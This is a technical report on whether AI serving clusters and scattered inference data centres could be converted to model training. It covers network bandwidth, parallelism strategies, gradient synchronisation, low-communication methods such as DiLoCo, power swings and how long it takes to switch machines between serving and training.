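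The shift towards dedicated inference hardware is clearer than its share of new capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all moved in this direction, and OpenAI and Nvidia have since done the same. However, most of what the four cloud companies are building can still train models. Adding the TPU 8i, Maia 200 and the later MTIA chips might raise the 2027 figure to a quarter of new capacity, but these chips are worse at training, or unproven at it, rather than incapable of it.

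The share may not keep rising, because AI workloads change faster than chips do. A company that buys very specialised hardware may find two years later that it bought the wrong kind. Meta gives this as its reason for releasing a new chip about every six months, and OpenAI gives the same reason for not splitting prefill from decode. Narrow designs can fall out of favour quickly. Nvidia lost interest in Rubin CPX about half a year after announcing it.

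## The network inside a cluster

Accelerators that can do the arithmetic of training must also combine their results, and how long that takes depends on the links between them. In most AI clusters, a scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins the chips inside a server or rack, and a scale-out network joins servers and racks through network cards, cables and switches. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives typical speeds for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, of 450 gigabytes a second for each GPU inside a server and 50 between servers. Manufacturers rate network cards in gigabits a second (Gbps), and 50 gigabytes a second is 400 Gbps.

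### Splitting a model across many chips

Engineers split a model over many chips in four main ways, and each puts different traffic on the network.

The gradient exchange in pretraining comes from data parallelism. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. An operation called an all-reduce then adds the gradients from all the copies and gives each copy the total. The traffic is heavy but infrequent, with one number per weight in each training step. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the smallest GPT-2 on eight GPUs. Its 128 million weights produce 256 megabytes of gradients, which the GPUs combine once per update.

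Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer. Every chip holds a slice of the layer's weights and computes part of the answer for the same tokens. The chips have to add up these parts before continuing, which usually takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, each all-reduce combines 50 megabytes, and a new one starts every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass. Each GPU has to send nearly 60 gigabytes a second, more than a 400 Gbps network card can carry, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within the scale-up network.

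Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of a few consecutive layers, each run on one chip or group of chips. Each stage passes its intermediate results to the next, and the matching gradients come back during the backward pass. In the same example, 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction per batch. Only neighbouring stages exchange data, so the scale-out network can usually carry it. Later stages sit idle until earlier ones finish, so engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another to reduce the waiting.

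Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes three steps in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold their chosen experts (dispatch), those experts process them, and the results return to each token's original chip, which adds them up (combine). Any chip may need to send data to any other, and the amounts change with the router's choices. Dense models produce far more orderly traffic. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites an analysis of a dense model with 175 billion weights in which 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data.

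Large training runs combine several of these methods. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs with pipeline and expert parallelism. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800, a version of the H100 made to meet export rules, has less than half the H100's NVLink speed. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token crosses the scale-out network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs within that server.

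### Synchronising a trillion-parameter model

The gradients of a model with 1 trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. A common way to combine them is a ring all-reduce, in which each copy of the model exchanges data only with its neighbours in a ring. The copies cut the gradients into chunks, pass the chunks round once while adding them up, and pass the totals round again so that everyone has them. With p copies and M bytes of gradients, each copy sends:

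2 × (p − 1)/p × M

With many copies, this comes to about 4 terabytes per copy. Suppose each copy occupies 256 GPUs in 32 servers, like the blocks Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Each GPU holds 1/256 of its copy's gradients and exchanges them only with the GPUs that hold the same part in other copies, so all the links can work at once. The exchange time is then 4 terabytes divided by the combined speed of the copy's links.

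A DeepSeek-V3 training step on a batch of about 63 million tokens took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. A step for a trillion-weight model like Kimi K2 would take a similar time on the same machines.

| Links for each copy of the model | Combined speed | Time to synchronise | Compared with a 20-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GPUs with 400 Gbps each | 12.8 TB/s | 0.3 seconds | Under 2% |
| 32 eight-GPU servers with 200 Gbps each | 0.8 TB/s | 5 seconds | A quarter |
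| One shared 200 Gbps link | 0.025 TB/s | 160 seconds | Eight times as long |

If the GPUs did nothing else while they synchronised, they would spend about 98% of their time computing in the first case, 80% in the second and 11% in the third. A lab in a hurry might accept losing a fifth of its GPU time to a network sixteen times slower than a good training network, but the single shared link in the third case makes ordinary training pointless.

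These figures depend on several simplifications. Real links run below their rated speed. Zhao and colleagues assume 40 of the 50 gigabytes a second, which makes every transfer take a quarter longer. Sending gradients in 32 bits would double the times. But 2,048 GPUs hold only eight copies of the model, so each sends 3.5 terabytes instead of 4. Software can also start sending the last layers' gradients while the GPUs are still working on earlier layers, which could hide most of the 5 seconds but very little of the 160.

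Synchronisation also matters more when the same batch is spread over more GPUs. On 16,384 GPUs, the batch needs only about 2.5 seconds of computing. A five-second synchronisation would take twice as long as that, and even a 0.3-second one would add about an eighth to the computing time. A lab can enlarge the batch to compensate, but beyond some size, the model learns little more from a larger batch.

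The most serious omission is expert traffic. DeepSeek represents each token with about 7,000 numbers, sending them to the experts at 1 byte each and back at 2 bytes each. With four servers per token and 61 layers, the forward pass sends about 5 megabytes per token. If the backward pass sends the same amount, each GPU sends about 300 gigabytes per step, roughly 20 times as much as its share of the gradients. A 400 Gbps card needs 6 seconds to send this, and DeepSeek wrote its training software to overlap the transfer with computation. Servers with a single 200 Gbps link would need about 100 seconds, five times the length of the step.

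A lab with such servers could still keep all of a layer's experts inside one server and use pipeline parallelism between servers. Dividing the 16 terabytes of training state across 32 servers puts 0.5 terabytes on each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory, so the state fits, but with little working space. Converting a weakly connected serving cluster to training therefore means redesigning the training run around it.

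More bandwidth helps less once a network is reasonably fast. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated a 256-GPU job on a DeepSeek model. The GPUs could overlap 53% of their communication with computation when the links between servers ran at 200 Gbps, 79% at 400 Gbps and 81% at 800 Gbps, although the links within each scale-up group also got faster each time. Some training systems have fairly modest links. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained the models in *Apertus* (2025), has 10,752 GPUs with 200 Gbps each. By the calculation above, 256 of them would synchronise in 0.6 seconds.

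### How operators wired older serving clusters

AI data centres often have a front-end network for general traffic and a separate back-end network for training. The 2024 survey lists model inference, storage and job management as uses of the front-end network. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes the same division in Meta's research clusters, where the back-end network used InfiniBand, a fast type of networking, to exchange gradients.

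A serving cluster could do without the back-end network as long as each model fitted in one server. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 405 gigabytes, so a server with eight H100s can hold it with room left for users' conversations. Each server is then a separate replica and needs only ordinary network links.

Google still sells machines for this kind of serving. Google Cloud describes A3 Edge, an eight-GPU H100 server, as designed specifically for serving and suited to customers who don't want a coordinated cluster network. A3 High and A3 Mega have the same chip with faster networks, and A3 Ultra has the newer H200. The table applies the earlier calculation to 32 servers of each type, using Google Cloud's listed maximum bandwidths.

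| Machine | Maximum bandwidth per server | Time to synchronise 1 trillion weights | Recommended for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 Edge | 400 to 600 Gbps, depending on region | 1.7 to 2.5 seconds | No |
| A3 High | 1,000 Gbps | 1 second | Yes |
| A3 Mega | 1,800 Gbps | 0.6 seconds | Yes |
| A3 Ultra | 3,600 Gbps | 0.3 seconds | Yes |

Google Cloud's recommendations in the last column reflect more than bandwidth, since the same list includes older A2 machines with at most 100 Gbps. But the table shows that a count of H100s is a poor measure of training capacity, because the fastest of the three machines with that chip can exchange gradients up to 4.5 times as quickly as the slowest.

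### Why large sparse models need faster serving networks

The move to sparse models has changed serving because an expert works efficiently only when it receives tokens from many users at once. A single server rarely has enough users for hundreds of experts. If an operator spreads the experts over many servers, each expert receives tokens from the whole group's users, and each GPU holds fewer experts, which leaves more memory for conversations. But for every token produced, the servers must dispatch data to the experts and combine the results in almost every layer.

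LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, rebuilt DeepSeek's serving system on 12 servers joined by InfiniBand, with 96 H100s in total. For decode, the team spread the model over 72 GPUs, half as many as DeepSeek used. Each server produced about 22,300 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as when the team ran a separate copy on every two servers with tensor parallelism. LMSYS attributes most of the gain to batches four times as large. For prefill, a group of 32 GPUs was up to 3.3 times as fast as the tensor-parallel setup.

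Zhao and colleagues calculate how network speed limits DeepSeek's token generation. Suppose each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts. At 50 gigabytes a second, sending the tokens to their experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches, computing one while the other's data crosses the network, and the model has 61 layers. The network alone therefore takes 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or about 15 milliseconds, per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. If eight GPUs had to share a 200 Gbps link, the same exchange would take sixteen times as long, and users would get about 4 tokens a second.

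An operator who serves a large sparse model this way must therefore buy a network that is also useful for training. DeepSeek's servers for V3 had eight 400 Gbps cards each, so the company could use similar machines for both jobs, and it moves some between serving and training over the course of a day. vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens a second per GPU on a cluster of H200s with the same model of InfiniBand card that DeepSeek used. Google Cloud's *Choose between general GPUs and clustered GPUs* recommends GB200 and GB300 machines for large models that run across several servers, and Google also recommends these machines for pretraining.

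Expert-parallel serving also resembles training in its timing. All the GPUs in a group have to finish each exchange before any can continue, so one overloaded GPU delays the rest. In vLLM, a GPU with no requests runs empty passes to stay synchronized with the others. The SGLang team kept 32 extra copies of busy experts to even out the load.

### The size at which the resemblance ends

Serving needs fast links only within a group of GPUs that shares one copy of the experts, and these groups are small compared with those used in training. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) tests layouts with 32 and 16 GPUs. DeepSeek's decode groups for V3 had 144 GPUs. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) notes that expert parallelism can cover a whole rack without using slower links. Google Cloud lets customers who use only one such rack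 leave out the scale-out GPU network.

Larger clusters don't seem to be more cost-effective for serving. Choi and colleagues modelled DeepSeek-V3 on clusters of 64 and 256 Hopper GPUs. The larger clusters gave less output per dollar on every network tested when users could wait 40 to 100 milliseconds for each token, though some did better when users needed a token every 15 milliseconds. They also argue that operators have overspent on serving networks. In their model, output per dollar rose by 6 to 27% when scale-up links ran at a third or two-thirds of today's speed. They acknowledge that communication matters, citing a 96-GPU serving system that spent up to 59% of its time on it.

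*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, calculating that each gigabyte per second of link speed can hide the expert traffic for about 6.1 trillion operations a second and that bandwidth beyond this ratio brings diminishing returns. The required speed depends on the chip and the model, so an operator can add more serving groups without giving each one faster links.

Training, by contrast, has to connect all the groups. Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres for this. Its *Infinite scale* describes a single network, far larger than any serving group needs, that links hundreds of thousands of GPUs with 800 Gbps between them.

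The new racks do narrow the gap, however. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for the 16 terabytes of training state of a trillion-weight model. Expert traffic can then stay on NVLink, and only gradients have to leave the rack. On Google's version, each group of four GPUs has 400 Gbps of general-purpose networking in addition to its scale-out cards. With the general-purpose links alone, a rack could send 4 terabytes in about 4.4 seconds, assuming the links ran at full speed and carried nothing else.

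Whether that is fast enough depends on the number of racks. Suppose each GPU sustains 0.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate that A.X K2's developers planned for on a similar chip. Eight racks, or 576 GPUs, would need about 25 seconds to process one of Kimi K2's batches, so synchronisation would add less than a fifth to that time. With 64 racks, or about 4,600 GPUs, processing would take about 3 seconds, less time than synchronisation. So a modern serving cluster without a training network can resemble a training cluster up to several hundred GPUs, but not in the thousands. The limit is much lower for older eight-GPU servers, because each copy of the model being trained has to span dozens of them.

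Many serving clusters will do better than this because their operators bought standard machines with all the scale-out cards. Their weak point may instead be the switch network, since an operator who expects little traffic between groups of machines can save money by installing fewer cables between the upper layers of switches. If those cables carry an eighth of what the cards can send, synchronising a trillion-weight model takes 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3. That delay is acceptable for a run on 2,000 GPUs but would slow one on 16,000 substantially.

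### Rewiring a serving hall

A lab could also upgrade the network. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost of several designs at 400 Gbps per GPU:

| GPUs connected | Layers of switches | Switches | Links between switches | Cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 | 96 | 2,048 | $9 million | $4,390 |
| 16,384 | 2, in eight parallel networks | 768 | 16,384 | $72 million | $4,390 |
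| 65,536 | 3 | 5,120 | 131,072 | $491 million | $7,500 |

The network costs $4,390 per GPU, far less than an H100, which has commonly sold for $25,000 or more. The network figures are estimates for new installations, and upgrading an existing network adds labour and lost serving time. A hall with 16,384 GPUs also needs a cable from every GPU's network card to a switch, which brings the total to about 33,000 cables. If all of them are optical, they need some 65,000 transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back.

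Installing the equipment may be harder than paying for it. Each server needs space and internal connections for up to eight extra cards, and a server designed for one or two may not have them. The distance between racks also matters. Microsoft gave Fairwater two storeys to place racks closer together and shorten the cables, but an existing hall is hard to change in this way. According to the 2024 survey, optical parts also use power, produce heat and raise the rate of network failures. So the lab has to test the new links before using them for a long run.

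Zhao and colleagues found that InfiniBand passes a small message between distant servers in 3.7 microseconds, compared with 5.6 for Ethernet, but InfiniBand costs much more and its switches usually have half as many ports. The delay matters for expert traffic, which consists of many short exchanges, but much less for gradients. A lab that only needed to join existing serving groups could therefore choose Ethernet, as Microsoft did for Fairwater.

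Operators rarely publish how long such an upgrade takes. Three to nine months is a plausible guess for a hall of this size, including delivery of the switches and optics, installation and testing. The lab could upgrade the hall in stages to keep most of its users online. A smaller upgrade might be quicker. Installing one 400 Gbps card per server instead of eight would require an eighth as many new cards and cables to the servers, and would bring synchronisation time down to 2.5 seconds. Even this upgrade would take too long for a run that has to start next month, unless the lab already has the parts and the servers have free slots.

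## Training across scattered data centres

Better wiring can join the machines in one hall, but a large serving fleet is spread across many halls in many cities. When no single site has enough chips for a training run, the lab has to divide the run between sites. Most of the traffic inside a training cluster would take too long over that distance, because tensor and expert parallelism exchange data in almost every layer. Suppose a message takes 8 milliseconds to travel between sites. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and in each one tokens would have to travel to distant experts and back in both the forward and backward passes. Those roughly 240 one-way trips would add about 2 seconds of delay for every small piece of a batch.

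Data parallelism works much better over long distances because the sites exchange gradients only once per step. Each site then needs its own full copy of the training state, about 16 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion weights, and an internal network good enough to train that copy. Many older serving sites would not meet the network requirement, even with good connections to other cities.

### Latency, bandwidth and batch size

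A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which a signal would cross in 24 milliseconds. Kimi K2's training took about 230,000 steps, so a delay of 24 milliseconds at every step would have added an hour and a half to a job that takes weeks, and a delay of 100 milliseconds would have added only about six hours.

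Bandwidth is a much harder limit. Two sites training a trillion-weight model have to send each other 2 terabytes of gradients, or 16 terabits, at every step. The table shows how much time these exchanges would take over a run of Kimi K2's length, if the chips did nothing else during each one.

| Capacity between the sites | One exchange | 230,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits a second | 53 minutes | 23 years |
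| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 14 months |
| 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 4 days |
| 300 terabits a second | 0.05 seconds | 3 hours |

The batch size limits how many sites are worth adding. If the batch stays the same, each added site leaves the others less to compute between exchanges. The lab can make up for this with a larger batch, but only up to the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to adjust the weights, but beyond that size the estimate is already good enough that extra tokens improve the model little.

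Research that Epoch AI cites suggests that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, so longer runs can use more sites. Epoch AI's hypothetical run trains a model of 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens, for which it estimates a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Finishing in 100 days would leave just under 5 seconds for each batch. To lose at most 5% of that time, the sites would need to exchange gradients in a quarter of a second, which would require a bandwidth of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second between neighbouring sites.

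A lab could afford such a network. Epoch AI puts the fibre and switches at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, excluding chips. But that estimate is for a system planned as a whole and built over years. A lab with serving machines already in 23 cities would have to get permits and dig trenches between them, so money alone wouldn't get the network ready for a training run next month.

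### Dedicated links between purpose-built sites

Companies have already split synchronous training runs between buildings. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that in May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta for this kind of work on a larger scale. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that a standard Fairwater site has one GPU building of about 300 megawatts, which holds more than 150,000 GB200 GPUs, and a 48-megawatt building for storage and CPUs. The racks use about 140 kilowatts each, stand close together and are liquid-cooled.

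Microsoft's AI WAN (wide-area network), a dedicated optical network, connects the two sites to each other and to the company's older AI supercomputers. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. The company says the network is meant to support training jobs that need more power and space than any one site has, and to let it move pretraining, reinforcement learning and other work between sites as demand changes. Software can keep the most urgent traffic inside a site and send only the rest between cities.

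Ontiveros and colleagues put the planned capacity at over 300 terabits a second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits a second. The sites are roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, so a message takes 6 to 8 milliseconds, depending on the fibre's route. For a trillion-weight model, the exchange would take about a twentieth of a second.

Even with this network, training would need a large batch to keep the GPUs busy. A model the size of Kimi K3 has 45 terabits of gradients, which would take 0.15 seconds to send at 300 terabits a second. Two Fairwater buildings with a total of 300,000 GPUs, working at the rate A.X K2's developers planned for, would process a batch of 67 million tokens in about the same time. If the GPUs didn't compute while gradients were being sent, they would be idle half the time. With a batch ten times as large, they would be idle about 9% of the time.

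When Microsoft announced its Atlanta site in November 2025, it named no training run that had used both the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that month that the first phase in Wisconsin was not yet operating. By then Microsoft had shown a design and a network, but the evidence that synchronous training works over such distances came from Nvidia's smaller test.

Fairwater also solves a different problem from that of a lab with a scattered serving fleet, because its sites are training clusters that can serve users. Serving sites elsewhere would benefit only if Microsoft's network reached them with similar capacity and their internal networks were fast enough to use it.

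### Synchronising once in many steps

A lab without such links can change the training algorithm so that the sites communicate less often. Most work on this descends from DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It borrows from federated learning, an older technique in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. DiLoCo divides the machines into islands, each with a fast internal network and a full copy of the model, and runs two loops:

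1. In the inner loop, each island trains on its own share of the data for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser and no contact with the others.
2. Each island then subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference records everything it learned in those H steps.
3. In the outer loop, the islands average their differences. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.
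4. Every island copies the shared weights and starts again.

With M islands, θ for the shared weights at the start of the round and θₘ for island m's weights at the end, the average is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The outer optimiser has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds when it updates θ. The 2023 work found that this gave much better models than simply replacing θ with the average of the islands' weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the islands could take as many as 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

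The early experiments used models of about a billion weights or fewer. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the drop in quality changes with model size. They trained models on one to eight islands that synchronised every 30 steps, and measured the final loss, a score for errors in predicting text. With eight islands, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, the loss with four islands was within 0.3% of that from ordinary training.

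At 10 billion weights, one island and two islands both did slightly better than ordinary training, by the same amount. The single island improved because the outer optimiser's momentum helps even when there is no other island to synchronise with. Splitting the run in two therefore did not measurably worsen the result.

These small differences in loss correspond to larger differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 23% more compute. The gap for four islands at 10 billion weights is therefore equivalent to about 6% of the compute, and the gap for eight islands at 2.4 billion weights to about 26%. Epoch AI interprets the same experiments less favourably, estimating that going from one island to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5, and that by simple extrapolation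 this factor would reach 6 at 10,000 islands. The same rule gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 islands.

DiLoCo also eases the batch-size problem. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size roughly doubles as the number of islands rises from one to eight, so each island processes about a quarter of the original batch instead of an eighth. The researchers also simulated the bandwidth needed between data centres to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 687 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo needed 28 when it synchronised every 300 steps.

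### Islands that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, every island still had to stop and wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. The method divides the model's weights into 24 fragments, and each island sends one fragment at every step while it continues training. A central program on ordinary processors merges the fragments from whichever islands report in time, giving more weight to islands that have processed more tokens. An island that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

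*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google simulation of eight data centres in which its training method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Douillard's team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with ordinary synchronisation. Existing connections between data centres can often supply that much bandwidth, so a lab could try this without laying fibre.

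Douillard, Rush and colleagues also ran an experiment much like borrowing a serving fleet at night. They started with four islands and added up to twelve more for half of the training work, to imitate machines that become free for part of each day. With all twelve, the run took 62% as long as with four alone, almost exactly what perfect use of the extra machines would give, since half the work went four times as fast. Ordinary data parallelism took 80% as long, and with only four extra islands it saved no time, because it had to copy the model to the added islands and then exchange gradients over slow links. However, the model had only 2 billion weights, and the day-night cycle was simulated.

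The method also tolerates differences between chips. Two generations of TPU trained one model together even though the slowest islands ran 18% behind the fastest, and the result matched that of a run in which every island waited for the others. A serving fleet that an operator has built up over several years would need this tolerance.

### Runs over the public internet

Companies that can't afford large clusters have pushed low-communication training further, since their participants may have only an ordinary internet connection. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion weights, the largest run of this kind when the paper was published that March. About 20 participants trained the model, each with eight B200 GPUs, according to *ImportAI 449*.

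Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position. This took 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. Exchanging changes only once every 30 steps brought the total reduction to more than 4,000 times. The participants stored the changes they left out and added them to later updates, so they eventually sent the small changes too.

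Most of these methods need each island to hold a whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used pipeline parallelism instead. It divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, and each participant's machine, often with a consumer GPU, held only one. The stages constantly exchange intermediate results, so the system restricts those results to a form about a hundred times smaller. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised run on H100s.

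*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that trained a small model across three supercomputers, synchronising every 1,000 steps. Communication took only 6% of the time, but the model finished with a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for centralised training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The gap is about 6% in loss, far more than Google found with larger models and more frequent exchanges.

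| Run | Weights and training tokens | Spread over | Communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion; 200 billion | 4 islands | Every 30 steps | Loss 0.29% higher than ordinary training |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion; 1 trillion | 8 islands | One fragment of 24 at each step | 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | About 20 participants | Every 30 steps, compressed 146 times | 67.1% on MMLU, a knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |
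| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines | Results between stages compressed about 100 times | Loss close to a centralised run |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | One small model | 3 supercomputers | Every 1,000 steps | Perplexity 34.7, against 28.2 |

Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet can produce a respectable large model. The two Google studies are better evidence on quality because each compared the same model trained both ways.

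These training runs have been small compared with frontier runs. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of what Kimi K2 took and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models with more than 100 billion weights, still well short of a trillion. Another possible problem is that most large models are now sparse, and each island can balance the load among experts using only its own data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that this did little harm in models that use up to 3.8 billion weights per token, but frontier models use many times more.

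### Power that rises and falls together

Power can stop a serving site from training even when its chips and links are good enough. In a synchronous run, all the GPUs compute together and then many wait for the network together, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each step. This causes the swings of nearly 19 megawatts at a 50-megawatt site.

Machines in a serving fleet also have power peaks, mostly during prefill, but requests reach different machines at different times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) simulates a serving site with real request patterns from Microsoft's cloud and finds that the racks' peaks don't coincide. The site's total power draw changes slowly, with a high in the afternoon and a low at night.

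An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 of them switching between the two at the same time would produce a swing of 67 megawatts, allowing for losses in the power supply. Training steps often last between 1 and 10 seconds, and large electricity grids have natural oscillations with similar periods, so regular pulses from a data centre could strengthen those oscillations.

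Operators can even out a training cluster's power draw by keeping its GPUs busy while they wait for the network. Engineers on a cluster of about 100 megawatts wrote a small program that gives each waiting GPU throwaway calculations. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that the program draws up to 800 watts and completely removed the power pulses caused by training. It works only on data in the GPU's registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, so it takes no memory from the training job, but it wastes electricity. At Fairwater, Microsoft combines similar software with power thresholds that the GPUs enforce themselves and with on-site energy storage, which evens out the load without wasting power.

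A lab converting a serving site could install the software quickly, but storage would take longer. The site also might not be able to run every rack at full power. Racks used for serving peak at different times, so an operator can install more of them than the site could supply if they all peaked at once, a practice that *From Servers to Sites* also models. Training makes all the racks peak together, so on such a site the lab would have to switch off some racks or limit the power of every GPU, and either choice would slow the run. Power limits are routine even on training clusters. The engineers on the 100-megawatt cluster chose 1,020 watts per GPU to keep their GB200 racks close to their power budget.

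Spreading a training run over several sites makes the power swing at each one smaller. With ten sites of 10,000 H100s each, the swing would be about 7 megawatts per site. If the sites exchanged gradients at every step, their swings would still happen at the same time, which could matter where several sites share a grid. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, each site trains at its own pace, so the swings would tend to cancel out.

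### What a scattered fleet could contribute

Serving sites with fast internal networks and several terabits a second or more between them could join a conventional synchronous training run. With a large enough batch, the run might lose 5 to 10% of its efficiency. Few existing serving fleets are likely to have such links outside a single metropolitan area or a network like Microsoft's.

Large sites on ordinary links would have to use something like DiLoCo. Suppose a lab has eight serving sites, each with 2,048 GPUs that can train a trillion-weight model. If it doubles Kimi K2's batch, each site needs about 5 seconds per step. Exchanging gradients at every step would take 3,200 gigabits a second for each site to keep up. Exchanging weights once every 100 steps would take 32 gigabits a second, or 8 if the lab compresses each number to 4 bits, and a large data centre can plausibly supply 8. That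 compression raised the loss by only 0.09% in a test by Douillard, Rush and colleagues.

If the run then needed between 26% and 50% more compute to reach the same quality, the eight sites would finish it five to six times as fast as one site could. The penalty may be smaller for a model this large, since it shrank as models grew in Google's experiments. Each additional site contributes less, and at Epoch AI's rate, 20 sites would do the work of about 11.

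Sites that can't hold a full copy of the model, or can't train it on their internal network, are of little use for pretraining. The pipeline method that Avraham and colleagues used could include them in principle, but it lost over a third of the efficiency on a model with under 9 billion weights. These sites are more useful for generating reinforcement learning rollouts, which requires much less communication.

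Using DiLoCo for the first time in an urgent run would also be risky. The lab has to choose the outer learning rate, the number of steps between exchanges and a new batch size, and it might not notice a poor choice until after weeks of training. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate hardly changes with model size, so a lab could settle it beforehand in small experiments. Google has done much of this preparation, but most labs have less reason to, because they can usually build a bigger cluster. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power.

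## How long it takes to move machines between serving and training

Serving fleets are less busy at night, so a lab could use some of their machines for training for a few hours at a time instead of taking them from users for weeks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each switch takes. A single server can switch in seconds or minutes, but getting a training run to work stably across thousands of servers can take days or weeks.

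### From serving to training

The operator first stops sending the server new requests and lets it finish those it has. DeepSeek's service produced 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user in February 2025 (Wenxuecity, 2025), so an answer of 4,000 tokens would take about three minutes. To save time, the operator can stop the requests and rerun them on other servers, but these then have to reread each conversation unless they receive a copy of its KV cache. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay. A server with eight H20s took half a second to reread a conversation of 4,000 tokens and about a minute to reread one of 128,000. Once idle, the server released its GPU memory in about one second.

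Starting the training job takes longer. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 28,000 training jobs at ByteDance. Salpekar and colleagues timed restarts on up to 98,000 GPUs at Meta.

| Step | Time | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for enough free machines | Usually about 100 seconds, sometimes hours | ByteDance |
| Assigning machines to the job | A few seconds; up to 5 minutes in the largest jobs | ByteDance; Meta |
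| Loading and starting the main software package | 20 to 40 seconds | ByteDance |
| Installing other software and running basic health checks | 100 to 300 seconds | ByteDance |
| Setting up the model and loading its saved state | 100 to 200 seconds | ByteDance |
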